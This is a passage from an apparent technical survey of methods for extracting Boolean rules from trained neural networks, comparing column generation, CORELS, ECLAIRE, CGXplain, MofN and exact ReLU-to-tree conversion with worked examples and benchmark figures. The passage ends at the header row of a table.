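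The pricing problem is a difficult integer program. Dash and colleagues could solve everything to proven optimality only on small datasets, including tic-tac-toe and mushroom. For the rest, they gave up the guarantee of optimality: they set time limits, switched to a quick search for clauses of up to five conditions when the solver got stuck, and used random subsets of the largest datasets. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) describe the time-limited method as a fast heuristic in a longer version of the work, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*. They also stress that the loss is only a stand-in for the ordinary error rate, so the formula with the lowest loss may not have the fewest errors.

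### Results on 15 datasets

Dash and colleagues compared column generation with three other methods that trade accuracy against size. Column generation had the best trade-off at every size on 7 of 15 datasets, while each of the others did so on at most two. The table shows five of the datasets from their cross-validated comparison with RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995 designed for accuracy.

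| Dataset | Column generation: accuracy | Size | RIPPER: accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% | 32.0 | 98.2% | 32.9 |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% | 9.9 | 89.9% | 56.4 |
| MAGIC | 85.3% | 93.0 | 84.5% | 177.3 |
| Adult | 83.5% | 88.0 | 83.6% | 133.3 |
| ILPD (liver disease) | 69.6% | 10.9 | 69.8% | 9.5 |

Column generation was at most one percentage point less accurate than RIPPER on all 15 datasets. On ILPD, however, two of the other methods returned an empty rule set and were 71.5% accurate. A better search of the training examples does not help when the patterns it finds do not hold for new examples.

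These rules describe the true labels, but the method works the same way with a network's outputs as labels, and CGXplain uses it to extract rules from networks. For comparison with the MAGIC rules above, ECLAIRE's rules for a network trained on the same task had an accuracy of 84.6% and a size of about 1,900 by the same measure, roughly 20 times as large. The two papers split the data differently, so the small difference in accuracy means little, but the split can't explain such a large difference in size.

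### Pruning rule lists with bounds

Finding *some* rule list that fits the examples can be easy. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) showed that rule lists can be learned efficiently if clause length has a fixed limit. If a perfect list exists, one can repeatedly pick any clause whose matching remaining examples all have the same label, make it the next rule, and remove those examples. But this list may be much longer than necessary, and the procedure fails if no perfect list exists.

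CORELS, which Elaine Angelino and colleagues published in 2017, looks for the rule list with the lowest loss, defined as the error plus λ times the number of rules. It starts from a fixed collection of clauses and builds lists from the top. Its main shortcut works because later rules cannot change the label of an example that an earlier rule has matched. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has a loss of 0.15. If the first three rules of another list already mislabel 13% of the examples, its loss will be at least 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16, whatever follows. With 1,000 clauses to choose from, CORELS can therefore skip nearly a billion ways to add three more rules.

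Two further bounds narrow the search. If two examples satisfy exactly the same atoms but have different labels, every rule list misclassifies at least one of them. And if two partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, they catch the same examples, so the search needs to continue only from the one with fewer errors.

When CORELS finishes, its list is provably the best one for the given clauses and λ. The bounds are most effective when λ is large, because the penalty on length then rules out long lists early. With a small λ or many clauses, the partial lists can fill the computer's memory before the search finishes, as they did in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's test on DNA sequences.

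### Optimising all clauses at once

*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) fixes the number of clauses in advance and optimises all the clauses together. A yes-or-no variable for each pair of literal and clause shows whether the clause includes the literal. The solver minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each literal. At the chosen setting, the penalty is roughly half an error on the paper's artificial datasets, so adding a literal lowers the total even if it corrects only one example.

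Their basic version also has yes-or-no variables for the output of each clause on each example. With 1,024 examples, ten inputs and 20 clauses, it has nearly 23,000 such variables in total. An improved version needs only a few hundred, because the constraints and the objective force the other quantities to be 0 or 1 anyway. A third version merges many constraints into fewer but brings some yes-or-no variables back. After two minutes, the three versions averaged 90.6%, 94.5% and 97.7% accuracy on 20 artificial datasets. After six minutes, the averages were 98.3%, 99.4% and 99.6%.

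The third version matched or beat all four competitors on each of nine standard datasets. Its average accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 97.5% for the next best method, which is based on logical satisfiability. The comparison leaves out column generation, which had already reached 100% on two of the datasets, mushroom and tic-tac-toe. Pammer and colleagues do not report the sizes of the rule sets or the optimality gaps, so it is unclear whether their rules are shorter or how many are provably optimal.

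The method works less well on larger datasets. On the adult dataset, which has more than 48,000 examples, accuracy stayed at 76.07% for the first 15 minutes. This is the share of the more common class, so the solver had apparently found nothing better than always predicting that class. Accuracy reached 80.3% after two hours. When the solver started from RIPPER's rules instead, accuracy was 84.8% after five minutes and 85.2% after two hours.

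The search is difficult partly because the clauses are interchangeable. A set of 20 different clauses can be written in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and the solver may waste time on many of them. Randomly removing 70% of the connections that RIPPER's rules did not use made the clauses less interchangeable and raised the two-hour result to 85.5%. But a solution found this way is at best optimal among formulas that use only the remaining connections.

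### Evolving rule sets

An evolutionary search keeps a population of rule sets, combines and randomly changes them, and favours the better ones in the next generation. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) used this method to extract rules from networks trained on three medical datasets. Each run maintained a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations. The changes included moving a threshold, adding or removing a condition, and swapping rules between two sets.

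Some runs rewarded only agreement with the network. Others also rewarded having few conditions, as a separate objective, and kept the rule sets on the Pareto front. This second approach can therefore in principle find formulas that a fixed λ would miss, such as the two-literal formula for XOR. The table gives averages over ten runs for networks trained on patients with typical measurements (the middle 80% of the data).

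| Dataset | Conditions, agreement only | Conditions, both aims | Accuracy, agreement only | Accuracy, both aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 72.4% |

Nearly all the conditions were therefore unnecessary. The breast cancer task is easy, since one or two conditions are enough for almost 95% accuracy.

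Kodavanti and colleagues report the rules' accuracy on the true labels instead of their fidelity to the network, but the accuracy figures still limit the possible fidelity. On the typical breast cancer patients, the network was always right, so the rules' 94.7% accuracy is also their fidelity. On patients with extreme measurements, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the shorter rules 92.5%. The two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients, so the rules described the network poorly there, with a fidelity of at most 83.4%, even though they were more accurate.

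The paper also states that rules evolved from the network were consistently shorter than rules evolved from the true labels. But in its table, they were not shorter in three of the nine comparisons where both aims were in use.

A further experiment replaced the training inputs with random points, labelled by the network. Accuracy on typical patients fell in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 points. Random combinations of measurements often describe patients who could not exist, and the network's answers for them may be arbitrary. The search then uses conditions to describe these answers. This is a good reason to draw queries from a realistic model of the inputs, as TREPAN does.

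### Program synthesis and richer atoms

*Program synthesis* treats the formula as a small program and searches a *grammar*, a list of permitted parts and ways to combine them. A simple grammar for rule extraction has three lines:

- A formula is an atom, "not" a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or "or".
- An atom has the form "f(x) is above t".
- f is an input, a constant, or a sum, product or power of other choices of f.

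The most direct method builds every formula in order of size and stops at the first one whose error is low enough, so no shorter formula in the grammar can meet the target. To save work, the search can discard any formula that gives the same outputs on all the examples as one it has already built. For instance, the two atoms p and q can form 10,240 expressions with four literals, counting different orders and brackets separately, but these have at most 16 different output patterns. The number of patterns grows quickly with more atoms, and the search becomes impractical after a modest number of literals.

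Nonlinear atoms increase the number of possible formulas further. Suppose an atom may also compare two inputs, each raised to the power 1, 2 or 3, with one of ten coefficients, as in "2x₁² > x₂³". Kodavanti and colleagues allow conditions of roughly this kind. For ten inputs, such comparisons add 8,100 atoms to the original 90, and the number of formulas with two clauses of two literals rises from 130 million to about 9 × 10¹⁵. Some are duplicates, since "x₁² > x₂²" means the same as "x₁ > x₂" when the inputs are positive, but far too many remain to try them all.

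There are still only 16,380 formulas with a single literal, and a computer can check those almost immediately. A richer grammar therefore helps when one complicated atom can replace a long formula, but makes the search harder when the answer still needs several literals. Coefficients that can take any value also make the search harder, because it has to fit them separately for each form of atom. Dhebar and Deb's method does this in two levels, with one search over the exponents and another that fits the weights.

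He and Little (2025) present a more optimistic result for trees in *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time*. Their result can be consistent with the hardness proofs if quantities such as the number of tests are fixed in advance. With fixed numbers of inputs and tests, the number of different oblique trees grows only as a power of the number of examples. But that power rises with the numbers of inputs and tests, so a polynomial-time search can still take far too long.

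### Comparing the methods

Every guarantee in the table applies only to the examples, atoms and measure of size used in the search. An optimal formula can still fail to match the network's behaviour on other inputs, or be much longer than one that uses better atoms.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | Nothing about size or error | Often seconds | Misses atoms that are useful only together |
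| TREPAN | Nothing about size or error, but enough examples for each test | Many queries to the network | Misses the same atoms, and depends on realistic queries |
| Column generation | A lower bound on the loss, and sometimes a proof of optimality | Minutes, with an integer program for each new clause | Leaves a wide gap, or no bound when the pricing problem runs out of time |
| CORELS | The best rule list for the given clauses and λ, if it finishes | Memory that can grow exponentially | Runs out of memory with many clauses or a small λ |
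| Mixed-integer optimisation of all clauses | The best formula with a fixed number of clauses, if it finishes | Minutes to hours | Can stay at a constant answer for a long time on large data |
| Evolutionary search | Nothing about size or error | About 20,000 evaluations of rule sets per run in NeuroRule | Gives different results in different runs |
| Building formulas in order of size | The shortest formula in the grammar that meets the error target, if it finishes | Time that grows exponentially with length | Never reaches longer formulas |

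## Rewriting rules about hidden units as rules about inputs

All of these searches also work when the atoms are conditions on hidden units. However, a rule such as "true if h > −0.37" may match the network's output perfectly, yet nobody knows what the condition means. Decompositional methods therefore need a further step, *substitution*, which replaces each condition on a hidden unit with conditions on the layer below until only conditions on inputs remain.

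Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, give an example that is small enough to follow by hand. They trained a network with two true-or-false inputs and two hidden layers on XOR. One unit from each hidden layer is enough to explain its output. Here a is the activation of the unit in the first hidden layer and b that of the unit in the second:

| x₁ | x₂ | a | b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.223 | −0.441 | false |
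| false | true | 0.746 | −0.231 | true |
| true | false | 0.702 | 0.521 | true |
| true | true | 0.923 | −0.372 | false |

A decision-tree learner finds these rules, starting from the output:

- The output is false if b ≤ −0.372, and true otherwise.
- b ≤ −0.372 if a ≤ 0.223 or a > 0.746.
- a ≤ 0.223 if both inputs are false, and a > 0.746 if both are true.

Substituting the third line into the second, and the result into the first, gives "false if both inputs are true or both are false, and true otherwise", which is XOR. Each step is exact because there are only four possible inputs. With real-valued inputs, the rules for a hidden condition are usually approximate, and there are often many of them.

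### Why the rules multiply

An early method called CRED used this kind of substitution for networks with one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended it to any number of layers. DeepRED handles one class at a time:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record every activation.
2. Grow a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer, and turn it into rules.
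3. For each different atom in those rules, grow a tree that predicts from the layer below whether the atom is true. Repeat this down to the inputs.
4. Merge the rules from the top layer downwards, deleting contradictory clauses and redundant conditions.

The merging step is the most computationally demanding because it can multiply the number of clauses. In CRED's own example, a class requires "h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6", and three rules about the inputs describe the first atom. If four rules described the second, combining each of the three with each of the four would turn the single clause into 12. In general, replacing each of a clause's t atoms with r rules produces rᵗ clauses.

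With several layers, the exponent grows too. Suppose a clause has three atoms, and any of four rules, with two atoms each, can replace each atom. The first substitution gives 4³ = 64 clauses with six atoms each. The second turns each of these clauses into 4⁶ clauses, for a total of 262,144, and the third gives about 4.4 trillion.

Many merged clauses are impossible to satisfy. For example, a clause might require an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. Deleting these clauses saves much memory, but 65 of the 141 runs that Zilke and colleagues report still did not finish. In 54 of these, the program exceeded its memory limit of about 10 gigabytes, mostly while merging. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, only 4 of 21 runs succeeded, and all four needed a preliminary step that removed unimportant inputs.

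REM-D, which Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) introduced in *REM*, uses a newer tree learner than DeepRED, C5.0. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that it also merges rules as soon as it extracts them, while DeepRED merges them only after extracting rules for every layer. Merging early saves time and memory, but the number of clauses still multiplies.

### Substituting whole clauses

ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication by treating a clause as a single condition. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. It then checks which training examples satisfy each clause, and grows a tree that predicts from the inputs whether an example satisfies it. Every path to a "true" leaf becomes a rule for the class that the clause predicted.

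Suppose one layer gives the clauses "t₁ and t₂" and "t₁ and t₃ and t₄". The older methods replace each atom, so with four rules per atom they produce 4² + 4³ = 80 clauses. ECLAIRE replaces each whole clause, so with four rules per clause it produces 4 + 4 = 8. It does this separately for every hidden layer and pools the rules, so the total is the sum of the layers' rule counts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time if the rules come from trees grown from the top down, with each split chosen by a measure such as information gain, and if growing one tree takes polynomial time. A tree grown from N examples has at most N leaves, so each layer gives at most N clauses, and ECLAIRE grows one more tree for each clause. With C5.0, the running time for d hidden layers of at most m units each grows no faster than d × N³ × m.

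The theorem bounds only the running time, not the number of rules or their fidelity. By the same reasoning, the final rule set could have up to d × N² rules, which is 3 million for three hidden layers and 1,000 examples.

Pooling the layers also makes the rules harder to use. Rules from different layers often describe the same region of the inputs, and a majority vote decides when they disagree. Readers therefore can't explain an output by pointing to one satisfied clause, as they could with a DNF, because other clauses may outvote it. Many of the rules seem redundant, since using only every third hidden layer on the MiniBooNE particle data halved their number and barely lowered fidelity.

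### Adding only the rules that help

CGXplain replaces ECLAIRE's trees with column generation and makes three changes to the procedure:

1. It starts from a pedagogical rule set, learned from the network's inputs and outputs, instead of an empty one.
2. It marks the examples on which this rule set disagrees with the network, and learns rules that predict these errors from the activations in each hidden layer.
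3. It rewrites each of those rules in terms of the inputs, and keeps the result only if adding it raises the fidelity.

CGXplain rewrites a hidden rule by building candidate clauses from its preset bin edges and picking whichever best matches the rule. Hemker and colleagues present rewriting hidden rules directly in terms of the inputs as an improvement on earlier methods. This is true for DeepRED and REM-D but not for ECLAIRE, which already did so.

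On the examples used for the check, fidelity can't fall below that of the pedagogical rules. Adding a clause to a DNF can change its output from "false" to "true" but never the reverse, so CGXplain's extra rules can correct cases that the pedagogical rules miss, but not cases they wrongly include.

### Results on XOR and MAGIC

| Method | XOR: rules | XOR: fidelity | MAGIC: rules | MAGIC: fidelity |
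|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 9,150 | 88.1% | 5,143 | 81.0% |
| REM-D | 3,337 | 88.2% | 3,617 | 81.1% |
| ECLAIRE | 87 | 91.4% | 396 | 87.4% |
| CGXplain, inputs and outputs only | 3.6 | 92.4% | 5.0 | 90.4% |
| CGXplain, with hidden layers | 3.6 | 92.4% | 7.4 | 91.5% |

The newer methods produce fewer rules with higher fidelity on both tasks. ECLAIRE's rules for XOR also mostly use the two inputs that matter, while many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D use the noise inputs.

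The figures for DeepRED and REM-D are averages over five runs, each with a different part of the data held back. On XOR, their standard deviations are nearly twice the averages. With five runs, this means a single run produced more than two thirds of all the rules. The other four REM-D runs averaged fewer than 1,000 rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also had to restrict the older methods' trees so that the methods would finish within six hours. On MAGIC, those trees could not split a group of fewer than 700 examples, while the limit for ECLAIRE was 50. These coarser trees probably caused part of the gap in fidelity.

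The one-point difference in fidelity between ECLAIRE and CGXplain on XOR means little. CGXplain's rules gave the true label on 96.7% of points but agreed with the network on only 92.4%, so that network must have been wrong on at least 4.3%. The network in the ECLAIRE paper was wrong on 3.4%. Hemker and colleagues list the same XOR results for ECLAIRE as the original paper, so the two fidelity figures probably refer to different networks.

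The difference in size is much too large for this to explain, though Hemker and colleagues overstate it for the MAGIC dataset, writing that ECLAIRE needed over 100 times as many rules when their table shows about 53 times as many.

### Recognising letters

ECLAIRE did much worse on the letter-recognition task, which has 26 classes. The network was 95% accurate, but ECLAIRE's rules agreed with it on only 55.7% of examples. Rules from DeepRED and REM-D agreed with it on about 4%, as random guessing would.

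Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the large number of classes makes substitution harder. With 26 classes, a clause about the hidden units typically covers less than 4% of the examples. A tree trained to predict whether the clause holds can be right over 96% of the time by always predicting "no", and then the clause disappears from the final rules.

An experiment in their appendix suggests that this was not the main problem. They repeated the extraction with CART, another tree learner:

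| Method | C5.0: fidelity | C5.0: rules | CART: fidelity | CART: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree trained on inputs and outputs | 60.3% | 468 | 85.2% | 1,094 |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 85.3% | 3,706 |
| ECLAIRE with the inputs as an extra layer | 64.7% | 1,842 | 88.8% | 4,800 |

C5.0 also did badly without any substitution, and replacing it with CART raised ECLAIRE's fidelity by 30 points, so most of the failure came from the tree learner. But with CART, ECLAIRE needed more than three times as many rules as the pedagogical tree for practically the same fidelity.

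Treating the inputs as an extra layer improved on the pedagogical tree by 3.6 points. This gain may come from combining information from different layers or from voting among more trees. A comparison with several trees trained only on the inputs could distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

### Do the hidden layers help?

Hidden layers are most useful for rule extraction when the network has already broken a problem into easier parts. A greedy tree fails on XOR because no single-input test has any information gain. But if a clause about hidden units holds exactly when x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, a tree that predicts this clause from the inputs can first split at x₁ = 0.5, which gains 0.31 bits. This is probably why ECLAIRE succeeded on XOR with the same tree learner that failed when trained on the network's outputs.

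Zilke and colleagues showed the effect more clearly with the parity of eight inputs. They built a network by hand that computes the XOR of pairs of inputs, then the XOR of pairs of those results, and so on. DeepRED recovered all 128 clauses and 1,024 literals of the function from 150 of the 256 possible inputs. A tree trained on the network's outputs never did better than chance on new inputs.

In the version with four inputs, DeepRED can learn each small XOR completely from 4 of the 16 possible examples. The examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of the first two digits, of the last two digits and of the two intermediate results. This depends on the network having been built from separate small XORs, and a trained network may divide up the work quite differently.

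Using hidden layers can also make the extracted rules worse. On one of Zilke and colleagues' artificial tasks, which a decision tree can represent easily, the pedagogical tree was both shorter and much more faithful to the network than DeepRED's rules. The researchers could not explain why.

On the benchmarks, better searches have removed most of the advantage. On XOR, CGXplain's pedagogical rules match its full version, and Bayesian rule sets, another pedagogical learner, reach 91.3% fidelity. Even an ordinary decision tree from the software package Weka, which Trieu and Son trained on the true XOR labels, reached 84.4% accuracy, against 52.6% for C5.0. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues always ran C5.0 with an option that first discards inputs that look useless. On XOR, those may include the two inputs that matter.

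Hidden layers raised CGXplain's fidelity by 1.1 points on MAGIC and by 1.0 on the MB-ER breast cancer task, gains about as large as the variation between runs. Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help more on harder tasks, since the largest gain (1.3 points) was on the FICO credit data, where the network was least accurate. Five datasets are not much evidence for this, and MB-ER doesn't fit the pattern well. In the ECLAIRE paper, the MB-ER network was the most accurate of those for these tasks, yet the gain on MB-ER was twice that on MB-HIST.

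### How errors accumulate

Every substitution is an approximation, so errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose that every tree contains three atoms and is wrong on 1% of examples. An atom in the first hidden layer then has an error of 1%. In the second layer, an atom's own tree adds 1% and each of the three atoms in that tree can add another 1%, so the error can reach 4%. It can reach 1 + 3 × 4 = 13% in the third layer and 1 + 3 × 13 = 40% at the output.

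This is the worst case, in which errors never coincide or cancel out. The real error is usually smaller, but a chain of trees that are each 99% accurate can still produce poor rules.

ECLAIRE makes only two approximations for each layer, however deep the network is. One tree predicts the output from the layer, and other trees describe the first tree's clauses in terms of the inputs. If there are three clauses and each tree is wrong on 1% of examples, the rules from that layer are wrong on at most 4%. CGXplain makes the same two approximations, but its final check discards a rewritten rule if the errors outweigh the benefit.

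### Different rules on each run

Extraction can give different rules because the algorithm makes random choices, the training examples change, or someone retrains the network from a different starting point.

Hemker and colleagues' test with different random seeds covers only the first of these. CGXplain gave identical rules every time, but ECLAIRE did not. One possible reason is that a tree learner may choose randomly between equally good splits. ECLAIRE grows a separate tree for every hidden clause, so this can happen in many places.

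CGXplain's rules still change with the data and the network. On XOR, it extracts an average of 3.6 rules, with a standard deviation of 1.8. ECLAIRE extracts an average of 87, with a standard deviation of 16, so its rule count varies less relative to the average.

REM-D's rule sets vary far more in size. Shams and colleagues reported medians of 137 and 103 rules for their two breast cancer tasks because the averages would have been misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later ran REM-D on the second task, MB-ER, and got an average of 1,573 rules.

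According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the REM-D team suspected that REM-D's results vary between runs because some starting points for training lead to hidden layers that are easier to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the multiplication of clauses. If the trees for three atoms give four rules each in one run and six in another, REM-D produces 64 clauses in the first run and 216 in the second. ECLAIRE replaces the whole clause, so a change from four rules to six is not multiplied. ECLAIRE's much smaller variation on the same tasks supports this explanation.

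Accuracy can also be unstable. Trieu and Son ran ECLAIRE on XOR networks with a single hidden layer. For one network design, the accuracy of ECLAIRE's rules ranged from about 65% to 99.5%, depending on which part of the data they held back.

### Ways to avoid substitution

Units in the first hidden layer need no substitution, because their weighted sums are already sums of the inputs. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this. It trains a new network whose activation functions are adjustable curves, and uses points such as the peaks and troughs of each curve as thresholds. A condition in its rules requires a weighted sum of a few inputs to lie between two thresholds.

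On MAGIC, their method produced 44 rules with an average of 1.9 conditions, an accuracy of 84.4% and a fidelity of 91.8%. This result is only partly comparable with the others, because fidelity was measured against their own network and a small decision tree classifies any input that no rule covers. The fidelities in their table for DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE, 89.3% to 89.4%, are the ECLAIRE paper's figures for MB-HIST. The MAGIC figures are 81.0% to 87.4%, so the improvement is larger than their table shows.

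However, the paper leaves out CGXplain, which has the same accuracy and nearly the same fidelity with 7.4 rules. The difference in complexity is larger still, since each Bern2Edge condition can involve three inputs. The total number of rules, conditions and non-zero weights is up to about 370 for Bern2Edge, excluding its decision tree, and about 31 for CGXplain, based on its published counts.

*Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes DeepRED as unsuitable for tasks with many inputs, such as classifying images. The paper's own method grows a small tree for each hidden layer and uses heatmaps to show how the tree relates to the input. NeuroLogic also avoids layer-by-layer substitution by linking conditions on hidden units to features of the input that people can recognise.

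Trieu and Son substitute, but they never merge the rules. Each hidden condition keeps its own name and definition, as in the small XOR example, so other rules can refer to it without repeating its contents. The result grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

On the ten-input XOR data, their rules were 92.6% to 94% accurate for five networks, compared with 91.8% for ECLAIRE in its original paper. However, their networks had one hidden layer instead of three, which makes the task easier. Their fidelity figures are not comparable with the others because they are based on the overall accuracy of the rules and the network. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of examples would count as a perfect match, even if they disagreed on 10%.

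Readers still have to keep track of the named conditions, and in Lage and colleagues' experiments each additional concept added about six seconds to people's response times. Trieu and Son accept that their programs may be hard to inspect by eye and suggest using them for analysis instead. For example, they counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules for a harder version of XOR with three relevant inputs. Only a few of the 128 units seemed to matter, so they trained a new network with ten. Its accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 91.9% for the original.

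## Exact rules and proofs that a rule holds

Most of the rules described so far only approximate a network. Exact rules are easiest to find for a single unit with true-or-false inputs. Suppose such a unit has three inputs with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a constant of −3.5, and fires when its total is above zero. One true input is never enough, because the largest weight is less than 3.5, but any two are enough, because the two smaller weights add up to 4. The exact rule is therefore "at least 2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃)".

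### Rules for a single unit

*Subset search* can find an exact rule for any such unit. It tries single inputs first, then pairs, then sets of three, and keeps each set whose weights make the unit fire whatever the other inputs are. It skips any larger set that contains one it has kept. Each kept set becomes a clause, so this example gives "x₁ and x₂", "x₁ and x₃" and "x₂ and x₃". But the number of sets doubles with each added input, and a unit with 25 inputs has about 34 million.

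Sorting the weights avoids much of this work. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, first make all the weights positive by negating some inputs. For example, adding 5 to both sides of 3x₁ − 5x₂ + 6x₃ ≥ 5 gives

6x₃ + 5(not x₂) + 3x₁ ≥ 10

where "not x₂" counts as 1 when x₂ is false. Without x₃ the total can't exceed 8, and without "not x₂" it can't exceed 9, so the unit needs both. Together they give 11, which is enough. The exact rule is "x₃ and not x₂", and x₁ makes no difference despite its weight of 3.

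Sorted weights also give a quick test for M-of-N rules. If the k smallest weights sum to at least the threshold and the k − 1 largest sum to less than it, the unit fires exactly when at least k of its n literals are true. The unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 passes this test for k = 2. If a unit fails it for every k and no literal is necessary or sufficient, the method splits on the literal with the largest weight and treats the true and false cases separately.

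The result is exact but can be exponentially long, and one tiny weight can make it much longer than necessary. With weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29, the last input never changes the output, and the exact rule is 3-of-6 over the other inputs. But the test fails because it includes the last input, so the method returns a nested formula with 34 literals.

Exact rules can also change a lot with further training. Liu and colleagues extracted a rule with four literals from a network that recognises edible mushrooms, and got the same rule when they trained the network to a loss of 0.0026. At a loss of 0.0009, the rule had more than 20 literals, even though they had limited each clause to three literals.

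### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, gave up some exactness for brevity. Their MofN algorithm treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable:

1. Group each unit's weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete groups that cannot change whether the unit fires, or that never do so on the training examples.
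4. Retrain the constants, keeping the weights fixed, to repair some of the damage.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true literals with a threshold.
6. Turn the weighted counts into plain M-of-N rules where this takes at most five rules.

In one worked example, a unit has four light inputs with weights of about 1.1 and three heavy inputs with weights of about 6.1. The light inputs add at most 4.4, so the total is at most 10.5 with one heavy input on and at least 12.2 with two. If the threshold lies between these values, the light inputs never change the result, and the rule is 2-of-3 over the heavy inputs.

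Averaging the weights loses exactness. Suppose the weights are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and the threshold is 3.95. The three pairs add up to 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, so the exact rule is "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". After averaging, every weight is 2 and every pair adds up to 4. The best remaining rule, 2-of-3, is wrong when only x₂ and x₃ are true. Changing the shared weight or the threshold can't fix this, because the three pairs would still have equal sums.

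Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on networks they had built from biologists' rules and then trained on DNA sequences. One task was to recognise promoters, short sequences that switch on a gene. The algorithm turned a promoter network with about 3,000 connections into nine rules. Subset search, which they had to cut short, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on average.

The MofN rules agreed with the promoter networks on 99% of training examples, compared with 87% for subset search. On a second task, finding the places where cells cut pieces out of a gene's sequence, the figures were 93% and 86%. But when the networks got an example wrong, the MofN rules agreed with the networks only 10% of the time on the first task and 31% on the second.

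The simplification may even correct some of the network's errors. On artificial problems with known rules, the MofN rules nearly always needed fewer training examples than the network to classify everything correctly. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the network's many small weights, which had picked up chance patterns and which the algorithm deletes.

### Writing a ReLU network as a tree

These methods assume that a unit is either on or off, which is roughly true of units whose activations level off at 0 and 1. A ReLU unit's activation has no upper limit, so an exact rule has to depend on the activation's value.

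This is possible because each unit passes on its weighted sum if that sum is positive, in which case the unit is active, and 0 otherwise. Once it is known which units are active, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The network therefore divides the input space into pieces with straight boundaries and computes one linear formula on each.

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

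h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output is true when h₁ + h₂ > 0.5. If x₁ > x₂, only h₁ is active, and the output is true when x₁ − x₂ > 0.5. Otherwise it is true when x₂ − x₁ > 0.5. A tree that first tests "x₁ > x₂" and then the matching condition reproduces the network on every input. It is equivalent to this formula:

(x₁ − x₂ > 0.5) or (x₂ − x₁ > 0.5)

Villani and McBurney proved in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of oblique tests. Beyond the first layer, an atom's weights depend on which earlier units are active, so the same unit gives different atoms in different branches.

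A network with N hidden units has up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive units, though some are impossible. In the example, h₁ and h₂ can't both be active. For one hidden layer with m units and n inputs, the largest possible number of pieces, according to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

With 100 units, the maximum is 5,051 pieces for two inputs but about 19 trillion for ten. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) showed that typical networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum, both before and during training. Even so, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts only for networks with 22 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits.

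Exact trees are therefore most practical for networks with few inputs. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted controllers for the hill-climbing car described earlier and for a cart that balances a pole in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. Their method leaves out branches that no input can reach, and the size of the tree grows only as a power of the width of the widest hidden layer. The formula above also grows roughly as a power, mⁿ, when the number of inputs n is fixed. The trees were meant for verification by computer. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the original network for the car, and twice as fast for the pole.

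Monke, Fresz and colleagues extended exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), but they warn that image tasks may still be too large for this method. Each test in a tree can involve many inputs, so they accept that people may not understand the trees and instead use them to calculate how much each input matters.

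### Keeping exact rules readable

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, keep the atoms simple by allowing only categorical inputs, such as a colour, and dividing any numerical input into three bins. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). After simplification, its hidden units are:

h₁ = max(0, 3 × red + medium + big − 3)

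h₂ = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

Each word counts as 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. The output is "ripe" when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. Both units equal 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other tomato, so the exact rule is "red and (medium or big)".

NN2Rules finds such conditions by searching each unit's sorted weights. It stores each condition with the linear formula that the unit follows when the condition holds, so that the next layer can use the formula. Lal and Mithal tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. They also tried a shorter list of only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

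| Dataset | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
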